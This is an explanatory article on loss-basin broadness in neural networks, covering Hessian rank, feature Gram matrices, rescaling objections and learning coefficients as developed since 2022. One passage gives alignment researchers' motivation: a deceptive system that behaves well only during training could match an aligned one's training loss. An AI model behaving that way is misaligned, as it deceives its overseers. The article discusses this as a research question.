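# Basin broadness and the number of orthogonal features in a neural network

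## Loss basins, and why their size seemed to matter in 2022

In August 2022, Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq published *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. They argued that the fewer and smaller the independent features a trained neural network computes, the further its parameters can move before its performance on the training data suffers.

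A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given an input x, such as an image or a piece of text, and a list θ of N parameter values, it returns an output f(θ, x). Training searches for values of θ that make the outputs on a fixed set of examples match the right answers. The training loss L(θ) measures the mismatch, often as a sum of squared errors. The usual search method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes θ by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates that direction from a few examples at a time.

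A loss landscape treats every setting of a network's parameters as a place on a map and the loss as the height of the ground there, so training moves downhill. A loss basin is a region around a trained network in which the loss stays low. Its broadness is how far the parameters can move, and in how many directions, before the loss rises noticeably. This distance can differ enormously between directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most directions are safe in large language models, but a short move along the worst one rapidly degrades every capability.

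Near the bottom of a basin the slope is zero, so second derivatives dominate the change in the loss. The N × N table of these derivatives, ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, is the Hessian, H. For a small displacement δ from the minimum θ*,

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The Hessian has N mutually perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and along each one this approximation is a parabola. The curvature of that parabola is the eigenvector's eigenvalue. The loss rises steeply along directions with large eigenvalues and is flat to second order along directions with an eigenvalue of zero. The rank of the Hessian is the number of non-zero eigenvalues.

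### From curvature to volume

Vivek Hebbar (2022), in *Hessian and Basin volume*, used these curvatures to estimate how much of parameter space a basin takes up. Take a minimum with zero loss, and count as the basin everything around it with a loss below some limit T. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue k, the loss at distance x is ½kx², which reaches T at x = √(2T/k). The basin is therefore an ellipsoid with these distances as its radii. Its volume is their product, times the volume C of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions:

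V = C · ∏ √(2T/kᵢ) = C · (2T)^(N/2) / √(det H).

The last step works because det H, the determinant of H, is the product of H's eigenvalues. Everything else in the formula is the same for every basin, so a basin's volume is proportional to 1/√(det H).

With two parameters, eigenvalues of 1 and 100 and a limit T of ½, the loss reaches the limit at distance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, so the basin is an ellipse with an area of about 0.31. Lowering the smaller eigenvalue from 1 to 0.01 makes the ellipse ten times as long and its area ten times as large, but the sum of the eigenvalues, known as the trace, only falls from 101 to 100.01. Hebbar complained that most flatness measures, perhaps all, in effect track the trace, because it is easy to estimate from the curvature in random directions. The determinant is harder to estimate. The full Hessian is unwieldy beyond about 10,000 parameters,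 though a technique called stochastic Lanczos quadrature can estimate the spread of its eigenvalues without computing the matrix.

The formula fails for real networks because some eigenvalues are nearly always zero. Suppose a network has three parameters and its loss is θ₁² + θ₂². The eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 0. The points with a loss below T fill an infinitely long cylinder of radius √T along the θ₃ axis, and the formula divides by zero. Dropping the flat direction from the product does not help much, because that amounts to giving it a length of 1, which is meaningless without knowing the scale of the parameters.

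Hebbar's repair starts from the observation that training never reaches most of this infinite volume. The parameters begin at random values, typically drawn from a bell curve with some standard deviation σ, so a flat direction should count for a length on the order of σ. Many training set-ups also use weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds the same small curvature w in every direction. Both considerations lead to adding a constant to every eigenvalue:

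V = C · (2T)^(N/2) / √(det(H + (w + c)I)),

where I is the identity matrix and c is roughly 1/σ². A flat direction now contributes the factor √(2T/(w + c)), which is large but finite.

Hebbar presented this as a crude model. It is unclear, for instance, whether the relevant bell curve is the initial one or one fitted to the size of the parameters at the end of training. A direction with zero second derivative may also curve at higher order, as θ⁴ does at its minimum. The Hessian does not capture this, but the learning coefficient, which researchers later adopted from singular learning theory, does. Still, the volume estimate gives broadness a definite meaning and ties it to information. If one weights the volume V by the initial distribution, so that all of parameter space has volume 1, then specifying the basin takes −log₂ V bits, and a basin half as large takes one more bit.

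### Why the size of a basin might matter

A training set rarely determines what a network will do on other inputs. Suppose every training picture labelled A shows a red circle and every one labelled B shows a blue square. A network that sorts by colour and a network that sorts by shape both reach zero loss, but they label a blue circle differently. Which one training produces depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

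Basin size is a plausible explanation for part of that bias, since a search from a random starting point should be more likely to reach a large basin than a small one. McDougall and colleagues gave this as a reason to study broadness. They also mentioned a hypothesis that broad solutions generalise better, meaning that they work better on new data. That idea goes back at least to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes it as fairly robust despite counterexamples from 2017. Together, the two ideas make up what *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) calls the volume hypothesis, which holds that among basins with low training loss, those that generalise well are much larger, and that SGD lands in them for that reason. Researchers have since measured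 basin volumes to test it.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, were interested in basins because they wanted to understand which goals a system learns. A system that shares its designers' aims and one that behaves well only during training could have the same training loss, so training loss cannot be used to distinguish them. In a comment on Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested that if SGD does tend to find flatter basins, understanding flatness might reveal what kinds of policies it finds, including whether they are deceptive. Shah knew of some evidence that SGD favours flatter basins but did not think it conclusive. McDougall and colleagues similarly wanted a theory of training that could one day answer the question "What goals is my AGI going to develop", given the architecture,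 the loss function and the data. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-level abilities.) *You Are What You Eat* (2025) still described the connection between networks' internal structure and how they generalise as something that mathematics had yet to clarify.

This hope assumes that the inductive bias can be read off the finished network. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) describes the alternative. If the features a network learns early determine which others it can learn later, then no static property of the final solutions, including basin size, can predict which of them training will favour, and one has to follow the order of learning step by step. The post is mostly agnostic about which picture is right, but it notes that strong path dependence would have advantages, since checks and interventions halfway through training would then reveal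 more about the final system.

### Flat directions and discarded information

Hebbar published *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* in May 2022, while working under Evan Hubinger in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The post proposes a cause for broad basins. It considers an overparameterised network, meaning one with more parameters than it needs to fit its data. The network outputs a single number, has N parameters and is trained on m examples, where m is smaller than N.

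A network's behaviour is the list of its outputs on the m training inputs. The parameter settings that produce the same behaviour form a surface in parameter space, which Hebbar calls a behaviour manifold. Fixing the output on one input imposes one equation, which removes at most one of the N dimensions of parameter space. Fixing all m outputs therefore leaves at least N − m dimensions, apart from exceptional regions of zero volume, which Hebbar sets aside. A manifold on which every training output is correct is a solution manifold. Solution manifolds generally extend to infinity, so Hebbar compares their dimensions instead of their volumes. He expected that, other things being equal, training would end more often on a manifold of higher dimension, because it would be reached from a larger part of parameter space.

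More than N − m dimensions are left when some of the equations repeat one another. Suppose there are three parameters and two examples. Each example divides the parameter space into sheets of constant output. If the two families of sheets cross, they intersect in lines, and the parameters can move in one dimension without changing either output. If the sheets are parallel, any move that preserves the first output also preserves the second, so the parameters can move in two dimensions. Shah describes a minimum with N − m + 5 free directions as one where five of the data points "didn't matter", because the other examples already imposed the same constraints there.

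Hebbar makes this exact with behavioural gradients. The behavioural gradient gᵢ is the gradient of the output on input xᵢ with respect to all the parameters, so a small move δ changes that output by about gᵢ·δ. A move leaves every training output unchanged to first order only if it is perpendicular to all m gradients. Let G be the matrix with the gradients as its columns. Its rank is the number of linearly independent gradients, those that one cannot build by adding and scaling the others, and so N − rank(G) directions are free. This gives

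dim(behaviour manifold) ≤ N − rank(G).

The relation is an inequality because moving in a direction can leave the network's output unchanged to first order but still change it at higher order. For example, a network with one parameter θ and output θ² has zero gradient at θ = 0, but any move away from that point changes the output.

The same matrix fixes the Hessian. For a loss equal to the sum of squared errors, two rounds of differentiation produce 2 Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ plus a second sum in which each term contains the error on one example. When the network fits every example perfectly, those errors are zero, and what remains is

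H = 2GGᵀ.

A matrix of this form has the same rank as G. The Hessian therefore has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, and fewer wherever the behavioural gradients are linearly dependent. Hebbar initially stated that the Hessian and G have equal rank at any local minimum. When a commenter questioned this, he agreed that a perfect fit guarantees equal rank, but that it could fail at a local minimum with remaining errors.

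Hebbar summarizes the argument as a chain: flat basin ≈ low-rank Hessian = low-rank G ≈ high manifold dimension. The links differ in strength. The equality between the ranks of the Hessian and G follows from linear algebra. The link between low-rank G and high manifold dimension rests on the inequality above, which holds in only one direction. Hebbar calls the link between flat basins and low-rank Hessians a correlation.

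Hebbar uses the loss of information to explain why a network's behavioural gradients would be dependent. Suppose several training inputs produce identical activations at some intermediate layer. Their gradients are then identical for every later parameter and can differ only in the entries for earlier parameters. If there are p earlier parameters, these gradients together span at most p + 1 dimensions, however many inputs there are. The earlier the layer at which the activations become identical, the smaller p is. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative, strengthen the effect because a unit stuck at zero passes back no gradient to the weights before it.

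Suppose a network classifies numbers as positive or not, and its first layer already outputs exactly 1 for every positive training input and exactly 0 for every negative one, with enough slack that small changes to the layer's weights don't affect these outputs. All positive inputs then share one behavioural gradient and all negative inputs share another, so a hundred examples constrain the parameters in at most two directions.

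One commenter doubted that this was an explanation. The commenter argued that if losing information means that the network cannot distinguish certain inputs, then this is nearly the same as saying that the gradients are dependent, and the supposed cause only restates the effect. Hebbar had claimed only that low rank strongly suggests a loss of information, and asked in response for a plausible mechanism that would produce low rank without one. The layered argument is more than a definition, since it relates the number of free directions to where in the network distinctions disappear. But it only supports the inference from lost information to low rank, not the reverse.

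### The first experiments

Hebbar had begun to test whether manifold dimension predicts which solution training finds. In early results from very small networks, with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, neither manifold dimension nor the complexity of the circuit the network implemented predicted the outcome well. Hebbar reported in an update dated 19 May that, on ultra-small datasets, training ended at a Hessian of reduced rank less often as networks became more overparameterised. If flat basins attract training because of their extra dimensions, one would not expect spare parameters to make them rarer. The networks' behaviour on new inputs also became more consistent from run to run, and settled on something natural-looking that no simple circuit could model. Hebbar wrote of being "currently quite confused".

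*Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022), from another SERI MATS project, reports the same pattern in networks trained on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible examples. For each of several network widths, the team trained 150 networks from random starting points, then counted the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. They had expected most runs to reach the maximum number of flat directions that the data allowed. The most common result was slightly below that maximum, and fewer runs reached it as the networks grew wider.

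These are toy networks, and four data points are little evidence about a language model. Still, the result suggests that counting flat directions leaves out something important. Hebbar guessed that less-flat basins are more available in larger networks. In the comments on his post, Oliver Sourbut proposed that the flattest basins might each be the largest but so few that together they make up a negligible share of the volume, and Hebbar thought this roughly correct. This would happen because neurons are interchangeable. If a solution needs only one of ten hidden neurons, there are 10 ways to choose it; if it needs five, there are 252. The solution that uses fewer neurons leaves more parameters free, but the landscape contains fewer copies of it. Hebbar called the number of manifolds the most important factor the post had neglected, ahead of their distance from the origin and the basin's width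 in the directions that curve.

Bushnaq, who co-wrote the August post three months later, commented that the curved directions matter a great deal for volume once one accounts for the limited range in which parameters start. His reason was that an incredibly steep direction and one half as wide as the starting range both count as "not flat". The ellipsoid formula supports him, since every eigenvalue enters the determinant, while the rank depends only on how many of them are zero. A reader of the XOR experiment made the same objection, arguing that a narrow cylindrical hole in a level floor can be harder to fall into than a wide, sloping pit, even if the bottom of the pit is a single point.

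## The argument of August 2022 and the first objections

Hebbar's rank argument counts the flat directions in a basin but doesn't explain how sharply the other directions curve. McDougall and colleagues tried to explain both in their August post. They calculated every entry of the Hessian for a perfectly fitted network and interpreted the entries as overlaps between features.

### The Hessian as a table of overlaps

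Write the training loss as a sum over the examples, L(θ) = Σₓ ℓ(f(x, θ), y(x)), where y(x) is the right answer for input x and ℓ is the loss on one example. The derivation assumes that the network outputs a single number and that the parameters θ* fit every example perfectly. (The post omits the ½ from the second-order expansion ½ δᵀHδ, which affects neither which directions are flat nor how their curvatures compare.)

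To find the entries of H, differentiate L with respect to one parameter and then another. By the chain rule, the first derivative is

∂L/∂θⱼ = Σₓ ℓ′ · ∂f/∂θⱼ,

where ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss on an example changes with the network's output. The second differentiation gives

∂²L/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = Σₓ [ ℓ″ · (∂f/∂θⱼ)(∂f/∂θₖ) + ℓ′ · ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂θₖ ].

The second term vanishes because the loss on each example is at its minimum, so ℓ′ is zero for every x. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this, although the post gives it as the reason. Squared error, for example, is convex everywhere, but its slope is zero only where the output matches the target.

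A minimum of the total loss isn't enough either. Suppose a network has one parameter θ and output θ², and its only training example has a target output of −1. The loss ½(θ² + 1)² is lowest at θ = 0. The output's gradient is zero there, so the first term is zero, and the Hessian, which is 2, comes entirely from the second term. A footnote in the post expresses uncertainty about what happens away from a perfect fit. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) calls the part built from products of gradients the Gauss-Newton matrix.

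With a loss of ½(f − y)² per example, ℓ″ is 1, and what remains is

Hⱼₖ = Σₓ φⱼ(x) φₖ(x), where φⱼ(x) = ∂f(x, θ*)/∂θⱼ.

The post treats φⱼ as the feature that belongs to parameter j. The inner product of two features is the sum of the products of their values at each training input, and the features are orthogonal if it is zero. A feature's size, or norm, is the square root of its inner product with itself. H is therefore the Gram matrix of the features over the training data.

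The eigenvalues now have a meaning. Along a direction v of length 1 in parameter space, the curvature is

vᵀHv = Σₓ (v₁φ₁(x) + … + v_Nφ_N(x))²,

which is the squared size of a combination of features. The eigenvectors of H give combinations that are orthogonal to one another, and each eigenvalue is the squared size of its combination. If an eigenvalue is zero, its combination is zero on every training input. At least one feature is then redundant on the data, since one can build it from the others. McDougall and colleagues concluded that, to second order, the number and size of a network's independent features determine how broad its basin is.

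The count is the same as Hebbar's. He counted the independent columns of his matrix G, which are behavioural gradients, and the August post counts G's independent rows, which are features; the two numbers are always equal. The post adds an interpretation of the rows and attention to their sizes.

### A worked example

The post's example is the network f(x) = a + bx + c cos x, with parameters a, b and c. Its features are the constant 1, x and cos x. The post leaves the data unspecified, but the result depends on them. Take the training inputs −π, 0 and π, where the cosine is −1, 1 and −1. The Gram matrix is then:

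| | 1 | x | cos x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| **x** | 0 | 2π² | 0 |
| **cos x** | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Its eigenvalues are 2π² (about 19.7), 4 and 2, so the rank is 3. The largest corresponds to x alone. The eigenvalue 4 corresponds to (1 − cos x)/√2, which is non-zero only at −π and π, and the eigenvalue 2 corresponds to (1 + cos x)/√2, which is non-zero only at 0. These two combinations are orthogonal, although the constant and the cosine themselves are not.

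If the inputs are instead −2π, 0 and 2π, the cosine is 1 at all three, so on these data it is the same function as the constant. The eigenvalues become 8π² (about 79), 6 and 0, and the rank falls to 2. Raising a by any amount t and lowering c by the same amount leaves every training output unchanged, but it changes the output by 2t at x = π, which is not in the training set. The network's formula is the same in both cases, so the number of independent features depends on both the network and its data.

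This example has no hidden layers. In a deeper network, the derivative with respect to a weight in the last layer is the activation that the weight multiplies. For earlier weights, the chain rule adds factors. The derivative with respect to the weight from input xᵢ to a hidden neuron is xᵢ times the slope of the neuron's activation function times the neuron's outgoing weight. In the comments on the post, Bushnaq described the behavioural gradient as showing what the network would look like as one big linear layer, for very small parameter changes. If many layers together approximate cos x for the last layer to use, that feature enters the gradient as cos x, however many parameters went into it.

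### Several outputs and other losses

Spencer Becker-Kahn, another SERI MATS scholar, objected in the same thread that most networks have more than one output. With k outputs, ℓ″ is no longer a number. It becomes a k × k matrix S of second derivatives with respect to the outputs, and the Hessian becomes

H = Σₓ J(x)ᵀ S(x) J(x),

where J(x), the Jacobian, has the gradient of one output in each row. Under squared error S is the identity matrix, and each extra output acts like an extra example. Under other losses one can't pull S out of the sum, as the post does with ℓ″.

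Bushnaq replied that a diagonal S would only weight the features in one part of the output more than those in another. He asked whether any loss used in practice had off-diagonal terms. Becker-Kahn then conceded that the point about the loss mattered less than it had first seemed.

The answer to Bushnaq's question is yes. Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, turns the network's raw scores (logits) into probabilities p and penalises a low probability on the right answer. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) gives the matrix for this loss as S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, so the entry for two different classes is −pᵢpⱼ. With two classes at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the diagonal entries are 0.09 and the off-diagonal entries are −0.09. Hebbar had already mentioned this exception in the discussion of his own post and suggested treating the probabilities, instead of the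 logits, as the network's outputs.

Off-diagonal terms are a minor problem by themselves. S has no negative eigenvalues, so it can be written as RᵀR, which makes H the Gram matrix of the adjusted features in RJ. The assumption of a perfect fit is a bigger problem. Softmax gives the right answer a probability of 1 only in the limit of infinitely large logits, and every entry of S shrinks to zero as that probability approaches 1. *Grokking or Glitching?* proves that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue then tends to zero too, provided that the first and second derivatives of the logits stay bounded. Every direction therefore flattens, whatever features the network computes. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, puts the minimum at finite logits, where S does not vanish. The derivation therefore suits classifiers trained with label smoothing better than those trained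 without it.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Becker-Kahn was more concerned that the post might simply have defined a feature as an entry of the Jacobian. The example also looked contrived, because f is linear in its parameters, so its derivatives do not depend on them.

Bushnaq answered that he used "feature" as the interpretability researcher Chris Olah does, for a function from the network's input to the activations of some neurons or to a linear combination of them. He denied assuming that f was linear, since the result would then hold everywhere, not just near the minimum. McDougall gave another reader a stricter definition, in which the combination of neurons must also represent some important and meaningful concept. In a longer critique in September 2022, Becker-Kahn still saw no clear explanation of how the derivatives in the Hessian were supposed to be features in the sense used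 in interpretability research.

The definitions do come apart, even in a network with a single hidden neuron:

f(x) = v · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

In Bushnaq's sense this network has one hidden feature, the neuron's activation. It has three parameters, so its Jacobian has three entries: the activation, and v·x₁ and v·x₂ on the data points that switch the neuron on. The activation is a linear combination of the other two, so the Hessian has rank 2 if those data points do not all lie along one line. If the neuron had 100 inputs instead of two, and the data were varied enough, the rank would be 100, though there would still be one neuron. Because the theorem is about entries of the Jacobian, it does not imply that a network with fewer features in the interpretability sense has a broader basin.

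Later experiments also weaken the connection between a basin and the features in a network's activations. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved trained networks along their flattest directions, correcting the weights after each step to keep the outputs nearly the same. They steered an image classifier with 22 million parameters towards activations as unlike the original's as possible. Its weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one per cent. Yet by a standard measure of similarity, its internal representations ended up less like the original's than an untrained network's were. One connected region of low loss can evidently contain networks with very different internal representations.

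### Mathematics that holds for any smooth function

In September, Becker-Kahn made a broader complaint about both Hebbar's post and the August one. Their calculations apply a few lines of calculus and linear algebra to a function f that could be almost any smooth function, so their conclusions should hold for almost any smooth function too. Becker-Kahn doubted that such conclusions would reveal much about deep learning. A better argument would have to use something specific to neural networks, such as random initialisation, gradient descent, layers or activation functions.

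Another objection in the critique was to the step from low rank to large manifolds of identical behaviour. A standard theorem gives the dimension of the manifold where the Jacobian has full rank, but little follows in general where it doesn't, because any closed set is the set of zeros of some smooth function.

Hebbar largely accepted this in a late reply. He said the written part of his post had only laid the groundwork, and his non-trivial claim, about how ReLU networks become degenerate, was in an accompanying video. But he no longer believed the exact form of that claim was relevant to practical networks. An approximate version, with something like a low determinant in place of low rank, seemed salvageable to him, but he doubted its value because he now had better ways of framing the problem. He did not think his post had held up well overall.

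Becker-Kahn's complaint seems right about the derivation, which is correct and easy. It is a weaker objection to the August post's proposal to define independent features using inner products over the data, because a definition can be useful even if the mathematics behind it is elementary. Testing whether this definition is useful would require experiments on real networks.

### A ceiling on the rank

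Hebbar had good reason to fall back from rank to the determinant. With several outputs, the rank can be at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. Cooper (2018) had proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that perfectly fitted networks typically reach this maximum. Her result covers networks with smooth activation functions, one output and more parameters (n) than training examples (d). After at most an arbitrarily small change to the labels, the Hessian at every perfect solution has exactly d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros.

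Suppose two networks, each with a million parameters, fit a thousand examples, one by learning a simple rule and the other by memorising. If both are typical in Cooper's sense, both Hessians have 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues and 999,000 zeros, so their rank doesn't distinguish the two networks.

Training may seldom find the exceptions. According to *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025), gradient descent in discrete steps will almost surely miss the regions of reduced rank, because they have zero volume. That would fit Hebbar's early finding that spare parameters made reduced rank rarer. But the result can't hold for every architecture. ReLU networks can have regions of reduced rank with positive volume, because a ReLU unit that is firmly off for some input stays off when the weights change slightly.

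The rank can vary more when a network has fewer parameters than examples times outputs, which Becker-Kahn noted is common. The rank is then at most the number of parameters, and every zero eigenvalue reflects a redundancy that holds across all of the data. But the derivation needs a perfect fit, which such a network generally can't achieve unless the labels follow a rule it can represent, so the count is usually least informative where the derivation is valid.

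Huang and colleagues avoid the second half of this problem by replacing the labels with the trained network's own outputs. The network fits these perfectly by construction, so the Hessian of the new loss is exactly a Gram matrix. They also relax the requirement of exact flatness, counting any direction in which a step of 1% of the weights' norm raises the new loss by no more than 0.05. In image classifiers trained on subsets of CIFAR-100, the share of such directions grew with network width and shrank as the number of classes increased.

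The second trend is weak evidence that harder tasks require more independent features. Each added class normally adds another output, which raises the maximum possible rank regardless of what happens inside the network.

### The same function at different scales

Among networks of equal rank, any difference in the second-order estimate of broadness has to come from the sizes of the eigenvalues. These sizes depend on how the parameters express the function. Take f(x) = abx, with ab = 1 and with training inputs whose squares add up to 1. The gradient of the output is (bx, ax), so

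H = [ b² 1 ; 1 a² ],

with the rows separated by a semicolon. Its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. At a = b = 1 the non-zero eigenvalue is 2, and at a = 10, b = 0.1 it is about 100. Both settings compute f(x) = x, yet the valley is about seven times narrower at the second.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had made the general point in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), five years before the August post. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the network's function unchanged. The Hessian changes from H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix that contains 1/α for the first layer's weights and α for the second's. D is invertible, so the rank stays the same, but the largest eigenvalue can become arbitrarily large. In deep networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once. If the Hessian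 has rank r and the smallest layer has s weights, then for any limit, some equivalent setting of the weights has at least r − s eigenvalues above it.

Rescaling therefore changes the sizes of the independent features but not their number. This is a problem for the August argument because, in typical overparameterised networks, every perfect solution has the same number of independent features, so only their sizes could favour one solution over another.

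One response to the rescaling objection is to specify which parameters one means. *Flatness After All?* (2025) points out that curvature depends on how one measures angles and distances between parameter settings. For a claim about what training finds, a natural choice is to measure them in the parameters as given, because random initialisation and gradient descent both work with those. If a and b are drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, they are far more likely to start near (1, 1) than near (10, 0.1). The objection is more damaging to the idea that flat basins generalise better, since how well a network generalises depends only on the function it computes.

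Another response is to compare functions at their flattest settings. If f(x) = wx is written as abx, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|w|, which depends only on the function. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, proved results of this kind for networks with one hidden layer that learn a target depending on only a few input directions. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which at a perfect fit is the average squared length of the behavioural gradients. One class of perfect fits that generalise badly stays far from the minimum sharpness under any rescaling. For ReLU networks trained on n examples, the sharpness of these fits is at least roughly √n times the minimum. Under further assumptions, including low label noise, every solution close to the minimum sharpness generalises well.

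These theorems restore a connection between flatness and generalisation in a simple setting with normally distributed inputs. They give some support to the part of the August argument about the size of features. They do not show whether the number of features matters, because the trace adds up the squared sizes of all the features, and a few large features can give the same total as many small ones.

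### The layer-by-layer proposal

McDougall and colleagues recognised that their single set of features exists only close to the minimum. For larger changes to the parameters, features in different layers no longer combine linearly, so only features within the same layer can be treated as one set of vectors. They proposed summing the products of each pair of neurons' activations in a layer over all training inputs. This gives a smaller Gram matrix, whose eigenvectors define combinations of neurons that are orthogonal over the data. After doing this for two neighbouring layers, one can rewrite the weights between them in terms of the new combinations.

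They hoped that each combination would represent one independent feature, so that signals from different units would no longer cancel out and the rewritten weights would show how much the network relies on each feature. This could give a measure of modularity, the extent to which a network consists of parts that interact little. They also asked whether polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, would mostly disappear in the new description, and planned to test this in small networks.

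Bushnaq claimed only limited mathematical support for this plan. He replied to Becker-Kahn that nothing in the derivation showed that this inner product was the right way to define independent features: "It's just a suggestive hint that it might be."

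## From Hessian rank to effective parameters, and the test of orthogonal features

The Hessian's rank is 0 both for a loss of w⁴ and for a loss that does not depend on w at all, but w can move freely only if the loss ignores it. Singular learning theory separates the two cases by measuring volume. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. Let V(T) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is less than T above its lowest value. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast that volume shrinks as T falls:

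λ = lim (T→0) T · d/dT log V(T).

If V(T), the volume of the region where the loss is below T, is proportional to a power of T, then λ is that power. The loss w² is below T when w is between −√T and √T, so V = 2T^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. For w⁴, the interval has length 2T^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, the volume does not shrink as T falls, and λ = 0. Lowering T by a factor of 10,000 divides the volume by 100 for w² but only by 10 for w⁴. A smaller λ therefore means a broader basin. The effective parameter count is 2λ.

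With two parameters, the zero-loss region can also cross itself. The earlier network f(x) = abx, with inputs whose squares add up to 1, does this when every target is 0. The summed squared error is then a²b², which is zero along both axes. At the origin every second derivative vanishes, so the Hessian has rank 0, as if both parameters were free. But each is free only while the other stays at zero, because moving both raises the loss. Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below T is 4√T · (1 + ½ log(1/T)). The logarithm changes too slowly to affect the power of T, so λ = 1/2, and the two parameters together count as one effective parameter.

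| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Hessian rank | Learning coefficient | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| independent of w | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a²b² | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a⁴b⁶ | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each direction with non-zero curvature contributes exactly 1/2 to the coefficient λ, and the remaining directions contribute zero or more, so λ is at least half the Hessian's rank. It equals half the rank when the loss is locally a sum of squares.

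The coefficient λ does not depend on how large the curvatures are. In Hebbar's ellipsoid formula, the volume is proportional to T^(N/2)/√(det H), so λ is N/2 whatever the determinant. The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues therefore does not apply to λ, since stretching a valley does not change the power of T. But the August post considers both the size and the number of features, and λ reflects only something like the number. Cooper's ceiling also still applies, since λ is d/2 for every typical perfect fit to d examples. Singular learning theory avoids this ceiling by using the loss over the whole data distribution instead of a finite training set.

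The 2024 post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives a different reason for giving up on the Hessian. The author thought that only the Jacobian, among the Hessian's components, was clearly relevant to generalisation, since the derivatives of the loss function mostly measure how far the outputs are from their targets. The author therefore preferred to study the Jacobian directly, through the neural tangent kernel, which is the table of inner products between the behavioural gradients of every pair of examples. In Hebbar's notation the kernel is GᵀG, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as GGᵀ. At a perfect fit under squared error, it therefore has the same limitation as the Hessian. For example, both are zero for f(x) = abx at the origin.

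A commenter used singular learning theory to argue that models with hidden layers always have degenerate minima, so an analysis that overlooks degeneracy is flawed from the start. For example, w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at their minimum, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6. The commenter thought the intuition about broad basins was largely correct but needed heavy caveats.

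### Effective parameters in a real network

By May 2024, Bushnaq had moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. That month, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) adapted the learning coefficient to trained networks. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside a network from its weights and activations, and the paper's premise is that parameters with no effect on behaviour obscure those algorithms.

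The standard coefficient is defined only at a minimum, which real training rarely reaches. It can also count too much freedom. When a network fits its data imperfectly, a nearby setting may have the same loss but make different mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure distance from the network's own behaviour:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ*)‖².

Any parameter setting with zero behavioural loss gives the same outputs as θ* on all n training inputs. Huang and colleagues later used the same method to avoid requiring a perfect fit.

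The other change is to use a nonzero loss scale T instead of taking the limit T → 0. A trained network is an algorithm plus some noise, and two parameter settings that differ only in the noise should count as the same. Bushnaq and colleagues define λ(T) = T · d/dT log V(T) and take 2λ(T) for the behavioural loss as the effective parameter count.

The paper illustrates this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. When the loss scale T is well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, the volume is about 2√T/c, and λ(T) is close to 1/2. When T is well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates, the volume is about 2T^(1/4), and λ(T) is close to 1/4. The paper misprints the crossover as c^(1/4) and the small-loss volume as 2√T/c². With c = 0.1, w counts as nearly one effective parameter at a loss scale of 10⁻⁶ but about half of one at 10⁻².

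At a finite scale T, the effective parameter count also depends on the sizes of the features. Suppose the loss is kw² and w can only range from −1 to 1. The parameter counts as one when T is below k, and as zero when T is above k, because the loss then never reaches T. Two networks with the same Hessian rank can therefore have different effective counts if one has many very small eigenvalues. How to choose T is an open problem, according to Bushnaq and colleagues. They suggest choosing it to suit the question, for instance by using the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

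### Three sources of free parameters

The paper then connects the count to a network's internal structure. Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight from neuron j in one layer to neuron i in the next, aⱼ the activation of neuron j, and pᵢ the total input to neuron i. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂f/∂pᵢ) · aⱼ(x).

Linear dependence in either factor, over the training data, makes directions in parameter space flat.

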